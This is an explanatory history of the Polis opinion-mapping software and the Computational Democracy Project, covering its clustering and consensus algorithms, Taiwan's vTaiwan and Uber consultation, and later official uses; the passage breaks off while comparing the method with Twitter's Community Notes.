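# The history of Polis and the Computational Democracy Project

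## The problem, the founders and the first version, 2011 to 2014

Polis is open-source software that lets a large group find out what its members think about a question and where they agree and disagree. The person or body that sets up a conversation, called the convener, asks the question. Participants answer in short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. The software uses these votes to draw a map of the participants, sort them into opinion groups of people who voted alike, and identify the statements that have support in every group. Colin Megill, Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren began building it in Seattle around 2012 as a startup's product. The Computational Democracy Project (CompDem), a nonprofit, now maintains it. Conversations have drawn from 40 to 40,000 people, according to *Polis*, CompDem's short definition of the software.

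The idea goes back to the mass protests of the years around 2011. In the Arab Spring, which began in Tunisia in December 2010, protesters who organised partly through social media forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt within weeks. Occupy Wall Street, a protest camp against economic inequality in New York's financial district, followed in September 2011. It started with an email: as The Nation's *From Occupy Wall Street to Occupy Everywhere* tells it, the magazine Adbusters sent its list of 90,000 people a Twitter hashtag and a date, and the idea spread from there. The internet had made it cheap to call a crowd together. It offered much less help once the crowd had to decide what it wanted, because thousands of posts do not add up to a position that anyone could put to a government. Megill's version of this, in an interview from late 2018 that appears in NetDem's *Innovating Democracy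 with Colin Megill* (2019), was that "you can't write a constitution on Twitter". (Not everyone in the squares felt the lack. One of Occupy's initiators, looking back in The Nation, thought the movement captured people's imagination precisely because it refused to negotiate with the political system.)

A more mundane problem than the politics was that nobody can read that much text. *System and Methods for Real-Time Formation of Groups and Decentralized Decision Making* (Megill, Bjorkegren and Small, 2015), a US patent application filed in September 2014, gives the example of someone with 10,000 people on an email list. If this person asks an open question, they can't read and organize all the replies. If they ask a yes-or-no question, they can see the result in a bar chart, but they learn very little. Polis' *Overview*, an older piece of documentation, makes the same complaint about the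 comment box at the end of a survey and the comment section under a news article, and adds that a pile of comments doesn't show whether a given view belongs to the majority. The developers' solution was to have each participant read some of the statements and vote on them, because votes, unlike sentences, can go straight into a calculation.

### The founders and their motives

Megill studied international relations at the University of Connecticut. NetDem reports that he became interested in collective decision-making during his last two years there, mostly out of frustration with the standard models of political decision-making. He later moved to Seattle, taught himself to program and worked on interface design and interactive data visualisation. Bjorkegren had been a software developer at Amazon. Small was a programs and systems analyst at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, also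 in Seattle.

Only an outline of how the three met is on record. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in a profile of the startup on 17 April 2014 that Megill and Bjorkegren met first and Small completed the team. Megill credited Small with helping, early on, to find and implement the algorithms. The profile also places the first meeting "a few years" after the Arab Spring and the financial crisis of 2007. That fits the financial crisis but can't be right for the Arab Spring, because by Megill's account in the same article the three were already at work by late 2012.

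Accounts of what prompted the founders differ slightly. According to the same 2014 profile, when the Arab Spring and the financial crisis hit, Megill wondered whether web technology could help large groups coordinate. In December 2015 The Coral Project, which developed community tools for news sites and where Megill was then working on the interface, named the Arab Spring and Iran's Green Revolution, the protests after the disputed 2009 presidential election. Neither account mentions Occupy, which appears alongside the Arab Spring in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (August 2018) and on Megill's personal website. A slide in *Pol.is & The Computational Democracy Project* (2023), which Megill prepared for a talk in Vienna, lists Iran's Green Movement, Tahrir Square (the centre of the Egyptian uprising) and Occupy. Participedia's *Polis*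 (2023), an entry in an online catalogue of participation methods, lists Iran's protests of 2009–10 and Occupy but not the Arab Spring.

GeekWire's account is the closest in time to the events, about three years after the Arab Spring, and draws on an interview with Megill. The Arab Spring is the best-attested inspiration because it is the only one that appears in nearly every account. Occupy is less well supported as an original inspiration because the two earliest accounts omit it, but it may still have been one. It happened in the founders' own country a year before they wrote any code, and a person could have several protests in mind and mention only two to a journalist. The financial crisis, mentioned in 2014, is missing from the later accounts, which list only protest movements.

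Both interviews suggest that the interest was older than any of these events. Megill told GeekWire that he had been thinking about how groups coordinate "for years", and the story about his time at university supports this. He also said that the three had first conceived of Polis as a tool for political leaders, though the early adopters came from data science and market research. The patent application does not mention protest, and lists educators, advertisers, politicians and managers as potential users. The application is weak evidence about motive, since applicants try to claim as many uses as possible.

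### Why the date is 2012

The evidence for the starting date is better, because two sources point to October 2012. The first commit (a stored change to the code) in the public code repository has a timestamp of 13 October 2012. In the April 2014 profile, Megill told the reporter that the three founders had gone from several prototypes to a working product "over the past year and a half". Counting back from mid-April 2014 also gives October 2012.

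The later statements agree but add less because the founders made them in retrospect. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues wrote in *Polis* (2021), the paper that set out the team's method, that they "initially developed" the software in 2012, and Megill's Vienna slides date the start of the project to the same year. On his website, Megill dates his work on tools for exploring complicated data from 2011, but he is describing his career, which includes software for tracking viruses and studying cells. At most, this leaves room for a year of thinking before the programming started. The first commit, from October 2012, shows only that somebody had begun to write and store code, so it does not establish when other people could use the software.

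### The prototypes

Most of what survives about the early versions concerns the display. The founders wanted participants to see the state of a conversation while it was going on, rather than have an analyst chart it afterwards, so they needed a display that people could read without training. Megill called this the biggest hurdle they had overcome and said it took "a solid year of work". Their first idea was to draw each participant as a dot, with lines showing who was linked to whom. With many people the lines become a tangle, and the team called the screenshots the "ball of doom".

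They dropped the lines and used position instead, placing people who vote alike close together. After months of mock-ups and feedback from early users, they also gave colour, shape and opacity separate meanings. Megill told GeekWire that they had read a lot of Edward Tufte, who writes about statistical graphics, and "stole a lot from cartography". By late 2015, when The Coral Project described it, the screen showed each group as a shape, with grey dotted lines joining its members' icons. Clicking on a group showed the percentage of its members who agreed with a statement, next to the figures for the other groups.

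Megill said that people who tried the prototypes loved the feeling of moving closer to their "tribe" on the map as they voted, though this was a founder's impression from testing his own product. Small and colleagues later reported that the full map engages some audiences, typically younger, more educated and more at ease with technology, but puts others off. The software therefore also offers a simpler visualization and a setting with no visualization. They added that nobody had yet studied how each setting affects people's behavior in a conversation.

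Megill also thought that his might be the first company to combine machine learning with interactive data visualisation in a web application that updates in real time. That may be true of the exact combination, but the basic idea already existed in universities. Four years earlier, *Opinion space* (Goldberg, Bitton and colleagues, 2010) had presented an interface for exploring a range of comments visually instead of scrolling through a list. It also used dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques for reducing data with many variables to a few. Small and colleagues point to two other related examples, the Inglehart–Welzel map of the world's cultures and DW-NOMINATE, which places American legislators on a scale according to their votes.

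The claims in the patent application cover a participant's response to a topic, the votes of others on that response, the use of dimensionality reduction to sort the voters into groups, and a display that shows each user where they stand among those groups. They show that this design was in place by September 2014. It was probably in place a year earlier, because the founders had filed a provisional application under the same title on 26 September 2013. In the claims, the display could respond to a change in the user's "preferred number of groups", whereas Polis now sets the number automatically.

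### The method, step by step

Small and colleagues give the fullest account of how Polis works, but they describe the software as it stood in 2021, and some parts were added after 2012. For instance, statement routing, the rule that chooses the next statement a participant sees, did not yet exist when Taiwanese volunteers ran a large conversation about Uber in 2015.

A conversation starts with the convener's question and usually some seed statements, so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who finds a view missing can write a new statement of under 140 characters for others to vote on. Many sources call these statements "comments". The convener can either approve new statements before anyone sees them or let them through and remove irrelevant and abusive ones later.

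Polis has no reply button. The founders left out threads because threads make it easy for one person to pull a conversation off topic. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, told MIT Technology Review that trolls also lose most of their motivation when they can't get into an exchange with anyone. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on a comparison with a version of Polis that has replies. The founders also drew on nonviolent communication, Marshall Rosenberg's approach to talking through conflict. They hypothesized that people who can see, in real time, their own group and the common ground between groups will find it easier to make progress on a deadlocked issue.

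The software puts the votes into a matrix with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. Agreeing counts as +1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, leaving many cells empty. The software drops everyone with fewer than seven votes, a threshold that Small and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. It then fills each remaining empty cell with the statement's average vote. If 100 people voted on a statement, with 60 agreeing, 20 disagreeing and 20 passing, the average is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4, and every remaining participant who didn't vote on it gets 0.4 in that column.

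With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a 100-dimensional space, which can't be drawn. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in this space along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most. These two directions become the axes of a flat map. The axes depend mostly on statements that divide participants, and hardly at all on statements that everybody likes. When new votes come in, the software starts from the previous axes and refines them, which lets it keep up with a live conversation.

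PCA begins by subtracting each column's average. On the statement with the average of 0.4, a pass becomes 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, so somebody who passes on a popular statement moves a little towards the people who rejected it. The filled holes all become exactly 0, so a person with few votes has a row made up mostly of zeros and ends up near the centre of the map, where they can be mistaken for a moderate. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements in the conversation and Cp is the number that this person voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 out of 100 statements moves twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call the approach "somewhat ad hoc". They also disclosed that a bug made the software count statements that moderators had removed as if the participant had voted on them, which weakened the correction in heavily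 moderated conversations.

A two-dimensional map loses information. In the Uber conversation, the first axis captured 22% of the variation in the votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of it.

The software then looks for clusters on the map with an algorithm called k-means. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. A first pass makes 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data sent to people's screens. A second pass combines these into two, three, four or five opinion groups. The software tries all four numbers and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how close people are to their own group compared with the other groups. A new number has to score best four times in a row before the display changes,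 because otherwise groups would keep appearing and vanishing early in a conversation.

The procedure uses only votes. It needs no information about age, party or place of residence, and it does not interpret the statements, so the same software works in any language. It always returns at least two opinion groups, even when participants broadly agree, so the existence of two groups on the screen is not in itself evidence of a divide. The groups do help participants see where they stand and what people who think differently believe, which is the purpose The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* presents for them.

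**Group-aware consensus.** For each group and each statement, the software estimates the probability that a member of the group agrees:

(1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 keep a small number of votes from producing an extreme estimate. With no votes, the estimate is 1/2, and if three out of three people agree, it is 4/5 rather than 1.

Suppose a conversation has one group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on every statement. Statement X gets 72 agrees in the large group and 4 in the small one. The estimated probabilities of agreeing are 73/82, or 0.89, and 5/22, or 0.23. Members of the large group are therefore about four times as likely to agree with X as everyone else. The software uses this ratio and a test of statistical significance to choose the statements that best represent each group.

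An ordinary poll would report that 76% of people support X. Statement Y, with 56 agrees in the large group and 14 in the small one, has only 70%. Polis ranks them the other way round, because its consensus score multiplies the estimates of all the groups:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
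| X | 73/82 = 0.89 | 5/22 = 0.23 | 76% | 0.20 |
| Y | 57/82 = 0.70 | 15/22 = 0.68 | 70% | 0.47 |

One low factor makes the whole product low, so enthusiasm in one group can't make up for rejection in another. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which takes its title from the nonprofit's other name for the measure, gives the purpose as countering the "tyranny of the majority". This part of the method may well be newer than the rest. The claims of the 2014 patent application contain no such score, and in its abstract Megill and colleagues still wrote of "consensus views of a majority of the group", which fairly describes statement X.

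Every group has equal weight in the product, whatever its size. In the example, the group of 20 counts as much as the group of 80, so each of its members counts about four times as much as a member of the larger group. This protects minorities, as the founders wanted, but it also makes the score depend heavily on where k-means draws the line between groups. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with an estimate of 0.7 in every group scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, although its support is the same. The score can therefore rank statements within one conversation, but it isn't useful for comparing conversations with different numbers of groups.

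## From startup product to open-source software in Taiwan, 2014 to 2018

In April 2014 the startup had a working product. Megill told GeekWire that the founders were funding it themselves for the time being and wanted to build a company that could support itself. They expected politicians, their intended users, to be slow to adopt a tool for "city scale conversations" with millions of people. So they planned to become better known first among data scientists, market researchers and websites that wanted to replace their comment threads.

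The selling point was a programming interface that let a customer's own software start a conversation and get a signal when activity died down. A firm releasing a new product could automatically send a link to a random subset of its users and did not have to check on it until there were results to read. Customer feedback led the founders to this feature. Until then, they had cared more about letting someone on a stage start a conversation in under ten seconds.

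There is no known record of investment in the startup after that interview, or of any revenue. Megill had other work, including helping to build the virus-tracking software Nextstrain between 2015 and 2017, though this doesn't prove that the startup earned too little to live on. Of the ten talks and podcasts he lists for 2015, nine were about web programming, and only the last, in South Korea that December, was about participatory democracy. In 2016 nearly all of them were about Polis or democracy. This change suggests that Polis became the main thing he was known for around 2016, because of its use in Taiwan.

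### How Polis came to vTaiwan

Megill had asked on Poplus, a civic technology forum, whether anyone wanted to work with Polis. He told NetDem that this was "just shooting in the dark". Chia-Liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), replied. g0v is a Taiwanese community of programmers and activists known for building alternative versions of government websites. Kao put Megill in touch with Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who became digital minister after the change of government in 2016.

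According to Liz Barry's *vTaiwan* (2016), an article for the civic technology site Civicist, the organisers of Taiwan's open-source conferences were stuck on an issue that divided their own community. Kao introduced them to Polis, which broke the deadlock by showing them the opposing groups and the points those groups shared. Tang and the other volunteers then began using Polis in vTaiwan, a public consultation process they were already running with the government.

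vTaiwan was a product of the Sunflower Movement. In spring 2014, students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days to stop a trade agreement with China that President Ma Ying-jeou's government was trying to push through. Technical crews broadcast the protest to the country, while groups of strangers in the streets outside debated policy with the help of sticky notes. Barry, who walked through the protest, thinks parliament later accepted vTaiwan mainly because the occupiers had outdone the government at demonstrating democracy. She is a sympathetic witness, but the government was undoubtedly weak. Polls at the time put confidence in the president barely above single digits.

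That December Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio who had been IBM's general counsel for greater China, went to a g0v hackathon. She asked the volunteers for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy rationally. According to Barry, she offered in return to make the result binding on the government. The volunteers had a site running within weeks.

The first version did not use Polis. It ran on Discourse, ordinary forum software, and the ministries had accounts there and agreed to answer questions within seven days. The first topic, a law on closely held companies, took only three months from the opening of the consultation on 1 February 2015 to a vote in parliament. But three volunteers had to moderate the forum full time, and a typical consultation reached only tens of people. Polis took over this part of the work. By 2016 the process had four stages:

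1. The volunteers advertise a Polis conversation through Facebook and through the networks of the groups concerned.
2. Scholars and officials respond to the results in a public meeting, which the volunteers broadcast.
3. The stakeholders meet in person, with one facilitator from government and one from civil society, while others follow online.
4. The government commits itself to the points of consensus, or explains point by point why it can't yet carry them out.

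Polis therefore set the agenda for the face-to-face meetings where people worked out the policy. The paper *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which Tang co-wrote, describes the process's aim as "rough consensus" on national issues.

### The Uber consultation, 2015

UberX, Uber's cheaper service, let people carry passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence. The transport ministry considered this illegal and taxi drivers opposed it fiercely, but Uber kept operating. Tang explained in a talk that vTaiwan's existing process didn't work for this case because its legitimacy depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing on a working group.

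The Uber consultation was probably the first test of the version of vTaiwan that used Polis, since Tsai introduced its final meeting as "vTaiwan 2.0". The Computational Democracy Project's case study *vTaiwan* presents it as the first test of vTaiwan itself, which can't be right. Barry counts it as the twelfth topic, and one official at the final meeting mentioned attending five earlier ones.

The consultation's 2015 date is well documented. *Sorting a Public?* (Moats and Tseng, 2023) reconstructs the conversation day by day, with help from a data scientist at the startup. A moderator entered the first statements on 30 June 2015, official voting began on 15 July, and the data run to 14 August. The meeting followed on 27 August, according to the transcript at archive.tw (2015). *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, dates the consultation to 2018.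 It cites Hsiao and colleagues (2018), so the 2018 date is probably the year of that paper rather than of the event.

Moats and Tseng counted 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* (2016) gives 3,000 participants, and g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, a draft by the volunteers, gives more than 4,000. Moats and Tseng's figure is the best one because it comes from the voting records. The others may include people who opened the page but didn't vote.

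The question was whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxi and car-rental firms. The original Chinese instructions, reproduced in *UberX 自用車載客*, asked people to start their statements with "I feel" and to put each feeling in a separate statement. A note explained that the purpose was to find different groups and the opinions they had in common, not to count heads. The warning was sensible because the participants had chosen to take part and were not a representative sample.

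The software sorted voters into four opinion groups on the first day of voting and three on the second. From the third day there were only two, which people came to call pro-Uber and anti-Uber. According to MIT Technology Review, within a few days the anti-Uber group was about twice as large as the pro-Uber group. Moats and Tseng found that the pro-Uber group was larger by the end.

Moats and Tseng doubt that the participants really formed two camps. Many people in the anti-Uber group liked the cheap rides, and many in the pro-Uber group wanted Uber to carry insurance and obey local rules. Shortly after the software settled on two groups, statements became more plainly for or against Uber, and they suspect that the display may have reinforced the division. They concede that the same order of events would fit a division that was already forming and showed up first in the votes. Their own map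 leaves out disagree votes, which could make the two groups look closer than they were.

According to MIT Technology Review, the two groups tried to win supporters by posting statements that everyone could accept, and refined them until seven had almost universal approval. These included calls for fair regulation, for private passenger vehicles to be registered, and for drivers to be allowed to join several fleets and platforms.

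The daily record makes the common ground look less spontaneous. The moderator's statements of 30 June, two weeks before the official start, included ones that Uber drivers should have insurance, that Uber should pay local tax, and that drivers should be able to work for different companies. At least some of the common ground was therefore in the convener's seed statements from the beginning. Participants didn't have to come up with these ideas themselves, though they could still have voted them down.

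The moderator also deleted or reworded many later statements. Barry's claim that Polis made the volunteer moderators unnecessary at this stage was clearly too optimistic. The deleted statements included three long complaints that Uber was operating illegally, two of which accused the government of failing to enforce the law. A shorter statement, probably the moderator's condensed version, urged the government to suspend Uber and added that citizens did not need to express opinions on the matter. It received the most disagree votes in the conversation.

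At the meeting on 27 August, Tang presented six joint recommendations and said that some of them contradicted each other. The transport ministry's representative responded first, arguing that Uber was a taxi business because it set the prices and assigned the trips, and that it was entering a market that already had too many taxis. Uber's representatives then cited the votes in their support, noting that about 80–90% of participants wanted new regulations. Another speaker objected to using the votes at all, saying that even if 80% of people think Uber's drivers are not employees, the law, not public opinion, determines whether they are.

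The parties did make concessions. As Shareable reported, Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the ministry. The taxi drivers' association was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on terms acceptable to both. On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Barry lists the resulting rules:

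- Taxis no longer had to be yellow.
- App-based high-end taxis could operate if they did not undercut the existing meters.
- The apps had to show the car, the driver, the estimated fare and the customer rating.
- Operators had to report each ride to the finance ministry for tax.

This did not settle the dispute. Uber relaunched in Taiwan around 2017 through rental-car companies, and in early 2019 the ministry proposed new rules for such companies. One clause would have made rental cars charge by the hour or day and return to the garage after every trip. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry had shut the company, its drivers and consumers out of the process, which vTaiwan was supposed to prevent. About 5,000 drivers protested against the clause in Taipei that April (Taipei Times, 2019). In a later talk, Tang described Uber as a registered taxi fleet that never charges less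 than the metered fare. The eventual result is close to the 2016 rules, but it came only after another regulatory fight.

### The claim that 80% of cases led to action

Many accounts of vTaiwan repeat its volunteers' claim that it has dealt with 26 issues and that 80% of them led to government action. The volunteers' draft page gives both figures as of the end of February 2018, using the phrase "some decisive government action". MIT Technology Review quoted the same figures from vTaiwan's website that August.

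Eighty per cent of 26 is about 21 cases, but the draft does not list them or define decisive action. It describes three accomplishments. The Uber rules and an act that allows small experiments with unregulated financial technology clearly qualify. For the third, on intimate images shared without consent, the draft mentions a Polis survey in the summer of 2017 and an online discussion, but no government action.

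Online alcohol sales count toward the 80% only under a generous definition. The finance ministry had been trying to write rules for these sales for years. In March 2016 about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan, and within weeks they had recommended that only a few platforms should sell alcohol and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their purchases at convenience stores. The government put these recommendations into a draft bill and sent it to parliament in late April. Barry, Megill and Tang all presented the case as a success on which opponents could agree. But the new government that took office in May withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

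The government was also not bound by the results. Tsai's offer in 2014 was one minister's political promise, and even the fourth stage of the process allowed the government to refuse if it gave reasons. By 2018 the legislator Jason Hsu, who had helped set up vTaiwan, was calling it "a tiger without teeth". Karen Yu, a legislator for the ruling party, said that it was not a high priority for the government and had at times nearly ended. The government used it only for digital economy issues, and Kao regretted that it had not tried vTaiwan on pensions or labour law, which mattered to more people.

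The 80% is also hard to cite as evidence for Polis because some of the 26 cases may not have used it. If Uber was the twelfth topic and the first with Polis, as many as 11 went through the older process.

Later fieldwork has not tested the claim. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, write that vTaiwan has contributed to "26 pieces of legislation". This counts all 26 cases as laws, which can't be correct if the alcohol bill is among them. Their own research was on a December 2024 consultation about AI regulation, which drew 104 voters on Polis and 44 people to a workshop in Taipei, far fewer than the Uber case. They also give the total number of participants as over 200,000, the same figure MIT Technology Review printed in 2018. It probably includes people who only watched. Barry, counting vTaiwan together with a related talk show, put the average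 at about 1,000 people per issue on Polis and 20,000 viewers for the broadcasts. At that rate, 26 Polis conversations would have drawn only about 26,000 people.

vTaiwan probably contributed to several changes in the law, but there appears to be no published count that supports the 80% figure.

Polis reached more people through Join, the government's own petition platform, which had nearly five million users by August 2018. Participating agencies must respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures. In one case, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers and sex offenders. They split into supporters, opponents and a third group that found caning too lenient, but the statements all three groups agreed on were about preventing the crimes, for example with alcohol locks in cars.

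### The open-source release

The startup released the code of Polis under the AGPLv3 at g0v's summit in Taipei in May 2016. This licence lets anyone use and change the code, but anyone who runs a modified version as an online service must offer its users the source code. Because people use Polis through a website and never install it, a company could have improved it on its own servers under the ordinary GPL without sharing the changes.

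According to Participedia's entry on Polis, the release was a response to requests from the Taiwanese government. This is plausible, but the entry dates from 2023 and doesn't name the official or agency that asked. Barry's article, written within months of the release, mentions no request, though she thought the release cleared the way for governments to use Polis in the long term.

In his interview with NetDem, Megill stressed that anyone can inspect open code and judge whether it is fair. This matters when an algorithm decides which opinions count as consensus. Open code also protects a government that builds a public procedure on the product of a three-person company, which might close or raise its prices. The government can run its own copy, as Taiwan later did. Gelauff lists polis.tw, a Taiwanese version with its own code repository, as running since 2023.

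Megill said in 2018 that the founders had "sacrificed a lot of income" by releasing the code as open source. He gave no amount, and without revenue figures it is impossible to estimate one. The licence still allowed the startup to charge for hosting or support, but it could no longer sell access to code that others could run for free. There seemed to be demand for the product. By August 2016, academics working with the city of Rome had approached the team, and several American state and federal agencies had shown interest. The startup had finally reached the political customers it was built for, just as it gave the product away. Megill concluded that governments that want open-source tools have to help pay for their upkeep. The nonprofit founded in 2018 would inherit the problem of funding that work.

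### Aufstehen, 2018

The largest early use of Polis was by Aufstehen ("Stand up"), a left-wing movement that formed in Germany in 2018 and asked its early supporters what it should stand for. Gelauff counts 33,547 participants, about 19 times as many as in the Uber conversation, and more than two million votes, 26% of them in the first 24 hours. The conversation is the largest of the 119 in his study and accounts for over a quarter of all their votes. There may be larger ones that he did not find, since nobody keeps an index of Polis conversations.

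Aufstehen used a fork, a separate copy of the code that its users can change without affecting the original. The AGPLv3 license allowed the movement to run a conversation of this size on its own copy without the founders' permission. Two years earlier, it would have needed an agreement with the startup.

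## The move to a nonprofit, 2018 to 2023

The Computational Democracy Project (CompDem) dates from 2018, but it took about two more years to replace the startup. Its *About Us* gives 2018 as the founding year and describes the organisation as a nonprofit continuation of Polis's open-source work. CompDem's Form 990 for 2024, reproduced on Siviq, a website on American nonprofits, also gives 2018 as the year of formation and lists Washington as the home state. The form gives the legal name as Math & Democracy, which does business as The Computational Democracy Project. Megill dates the transition to a 501(c)(3) to "between 2018 and 2020".

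The accounts suggest that the founders registered the nonprofit first and moved the work over gradually, which would explain these dates. In 2020, two years after its founding, CompDem received no donations or fees, and its only income was $11 from investments. The company, Polis Technologies Inc., also still existed, at least in name. In their 2021 paper, submitted in October 2020, Small and Megill listed both CompDem and the company as their affiliations, while Bjorkegren and another developer, Timo Erkkilä, listed only the company.

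According to Megill, the nonprofit took over the code, the main public server at pol.is, and the mission. He moved from chief executive of the startup to the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit maintains the code, which includes merging changes from other people's copies, some of which belong to national governments. The Computational Democracy Project's *CompDem Key Activities* lists other work, including research on new methods, a public knowledge base for conveners, and support for conversations that meet a high ethical standard.

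CompDem gives two reasons for the move. It wants engaged citizens and independent public servants to set the political agenda, instead of parties, special interests and pundits, and it wants to work out what machine learning could contribute to this over the next century. Since a company could also pursue these goals, the practical reason for choosing a charity was probably money. After the 2016 code release, the company could no longer sell access to the software, whereas a 501(c)(3) can accept tax-deductible gifts.

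The organisation had two employees in 2022. Cause IQ's *The Computational Democracy Pr* (the name is cut short), a profile compiled from the tax filings, lists Small as president, with pay of $112,000. The unpaid officers are Megill, Lynette Shaw of the University of Michigan, and Liz Barry, whose 2016 article is a main source for the early history of vTaiwan. The profile also lists Megill as president, without giving years for the titles. CompDem calls Megill the board president in its 2022 filing, so most likely Small ran the organisation as a paid executive while Megill chaired the board.

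### The 2021 paper and statement routing

The paper by Small and colleagues was the developers' first full account of their method, published nine years after the first code was written. They classed Polis as a wiki survey, a survey that its participants help to write, and noted that OkCupid and Netflix use similar methods to match people with partners and films.

The developers openly acknowledged the limits of Polis in the paper. It needs at least dozens of participants and tens of statements. It works badly for ranking options and for narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether to move a meeting. Early statements collect more votes than later ones, and moderators can bias the result by removing statements. The paper's case for the benefits is less convincing. Its main evidence that Polis builds shared understanding is the Uber conversation in Taiwan, which the developers analysed themselves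 and did not compare with any other way of consulting the same people.

The paper also gives the formula for statement routing. Routing matters because most people never see most of a conversation. In the 119 conversations that Gelauff studied, the median conversation had 128 statements and about 32 votes per participant. Until January 2018, every statement had the same chance of coming next. This is why the team had advised the moderators of the Uber conversation to keep the number of statements down. Since then, apart from a fault in 2025–26, the software has given each statement a priority:

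priority = [(1 − p)(E + 1) a (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²

- S is the number of votes on the statement, including passes.
- a = (A + 1)/(S + 2) is the estimated probability that a participant agrees, where A is the number of agrees.
- p = (P + 1)/(S + 2) is the estimated probability that a participant passes, where P is the number of passes.
- E, the extremity, is the distance from the centre of the map to the place where the software would put somebody who had agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. It is large for statements that separate the opinion groups.

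The last factor inside the brackets is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and approaches 1. Here are some results for statements with E = 1:

| Votes so far | a | p | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.0 | 20 |
| 10 agree, 10 disagree | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 agree | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.0 | 25 |
| 10 disagree | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
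| 3 pass | 0.20 | 0.80 | 6.3 | 0.25 |

The software then draws the next statement at random, with chances proportional to these numbers. If a participant has one new statement left and nine that are evenly split after 20 votes, the new one is drawn next about half the time. In practice it is probably drawn less often, because a statement without votes can't yet influence the axes of the map. Its E should therefore start near 0, which would reduce its priority from 20 to 5.

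The formula strongly favours agreement. After ten votes, as Gelauff points out, a statement everyone accepts has 121 times the priority of one everyone rejects, and after 30 votes the ratio is 961. This spares participants from voting on statements with little chance of agreement. But the first few voters can also push a statement down the queue by chance. Three passes in a row cut its priority by a factor of about 80, and it then waits a long time for the votes that could raise it again. A view held by only a small group is at particular risk if nobody from that group votes early.

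Gelauff also found that 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. Routing probably explains little of this, because the share is 80.2% among statements with as few as one such vote. People seem mostly to write statements that others accept.

Routing also interfered with an older part of the software, the correction that moves people with few votes away from the centre of the map. The correction assumes that people's first votes are typical of their later ones, but routing tends to show the most divisive statements first. Small and colleagues warned that the correction could therefore push people too far out early in a conversation.

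### Austria, the UN and the UK

CompDem's filing for 2022 describes three large official uses. The best documented is Austria's Klimarat, a national citizens' assembly on climate policy whose 84 members met over six weekends between January and July 2022. Facilitators ran five Polis conversations alongside it, one for each agenda topic, and Gelauff puts participation at more than 5,000 people. CompDem calls this the first use of Polis as part of a national citizens' assembly. An assembly gives a small group time to discuss a question properly, and Polis can add the views of thousands of people who may spend only ten minutes on it.

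The largest was a UN Development Programme consultation of young people in Bhutan, Pakistan and Timor-Leste. According to Cause IQ's text of the filing, it grew to include 30,000 of them. That figure is CompDem's own, and the filing doesn't break it down by country or separate voters from people reached in other ways. To reach those without internet access, the programme paid for electric tuk-tuks that gave free rides to anyone willing to talk to a facilitator and enter their views into Polis.

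In Britain, Policy Lab, a government unit that helps departments design policy, added Polis to its toolkit and ran ten national debates of one or two weeks each. CompDem concluded that the UK was the second country, after Taiwan, to run Polis as "national democratic infrastructure". That description is generous, because Taiwan's government had built Polis into Join, its petition platform, while the British debates show only that a government unit found the tool useful. CompDem also reported that its partners in the Philippines had by then trained more than 100 local government units.

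### Did Polis inspire Community Notes?

The most widely seen achievement that CompDem claims is Community Notes, which does not use Polis. It lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add notes to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and a note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and opened it to all American users in October 2022.

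In its 2022 filing, CompDem called the system "Polis-inspired." As evidence, it wrote that Twitter's engineers had said in their paper that they built on Polis's methodology. According to the filing, they had also told Wired magazine that Polis inspired the system and that a year of collaboration with the Polis team informed it.

The engineers' paper does not bear out the first claim. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, bring up Polis in their review of related work, as one of a few existing tools that reward agreement across a divide. They then explain how their algorithm differs: it has no opinion groups and places everyone on a continuous scale. It predicts each rating with this formula:

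predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The note's score is i_n, the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency can't explain.

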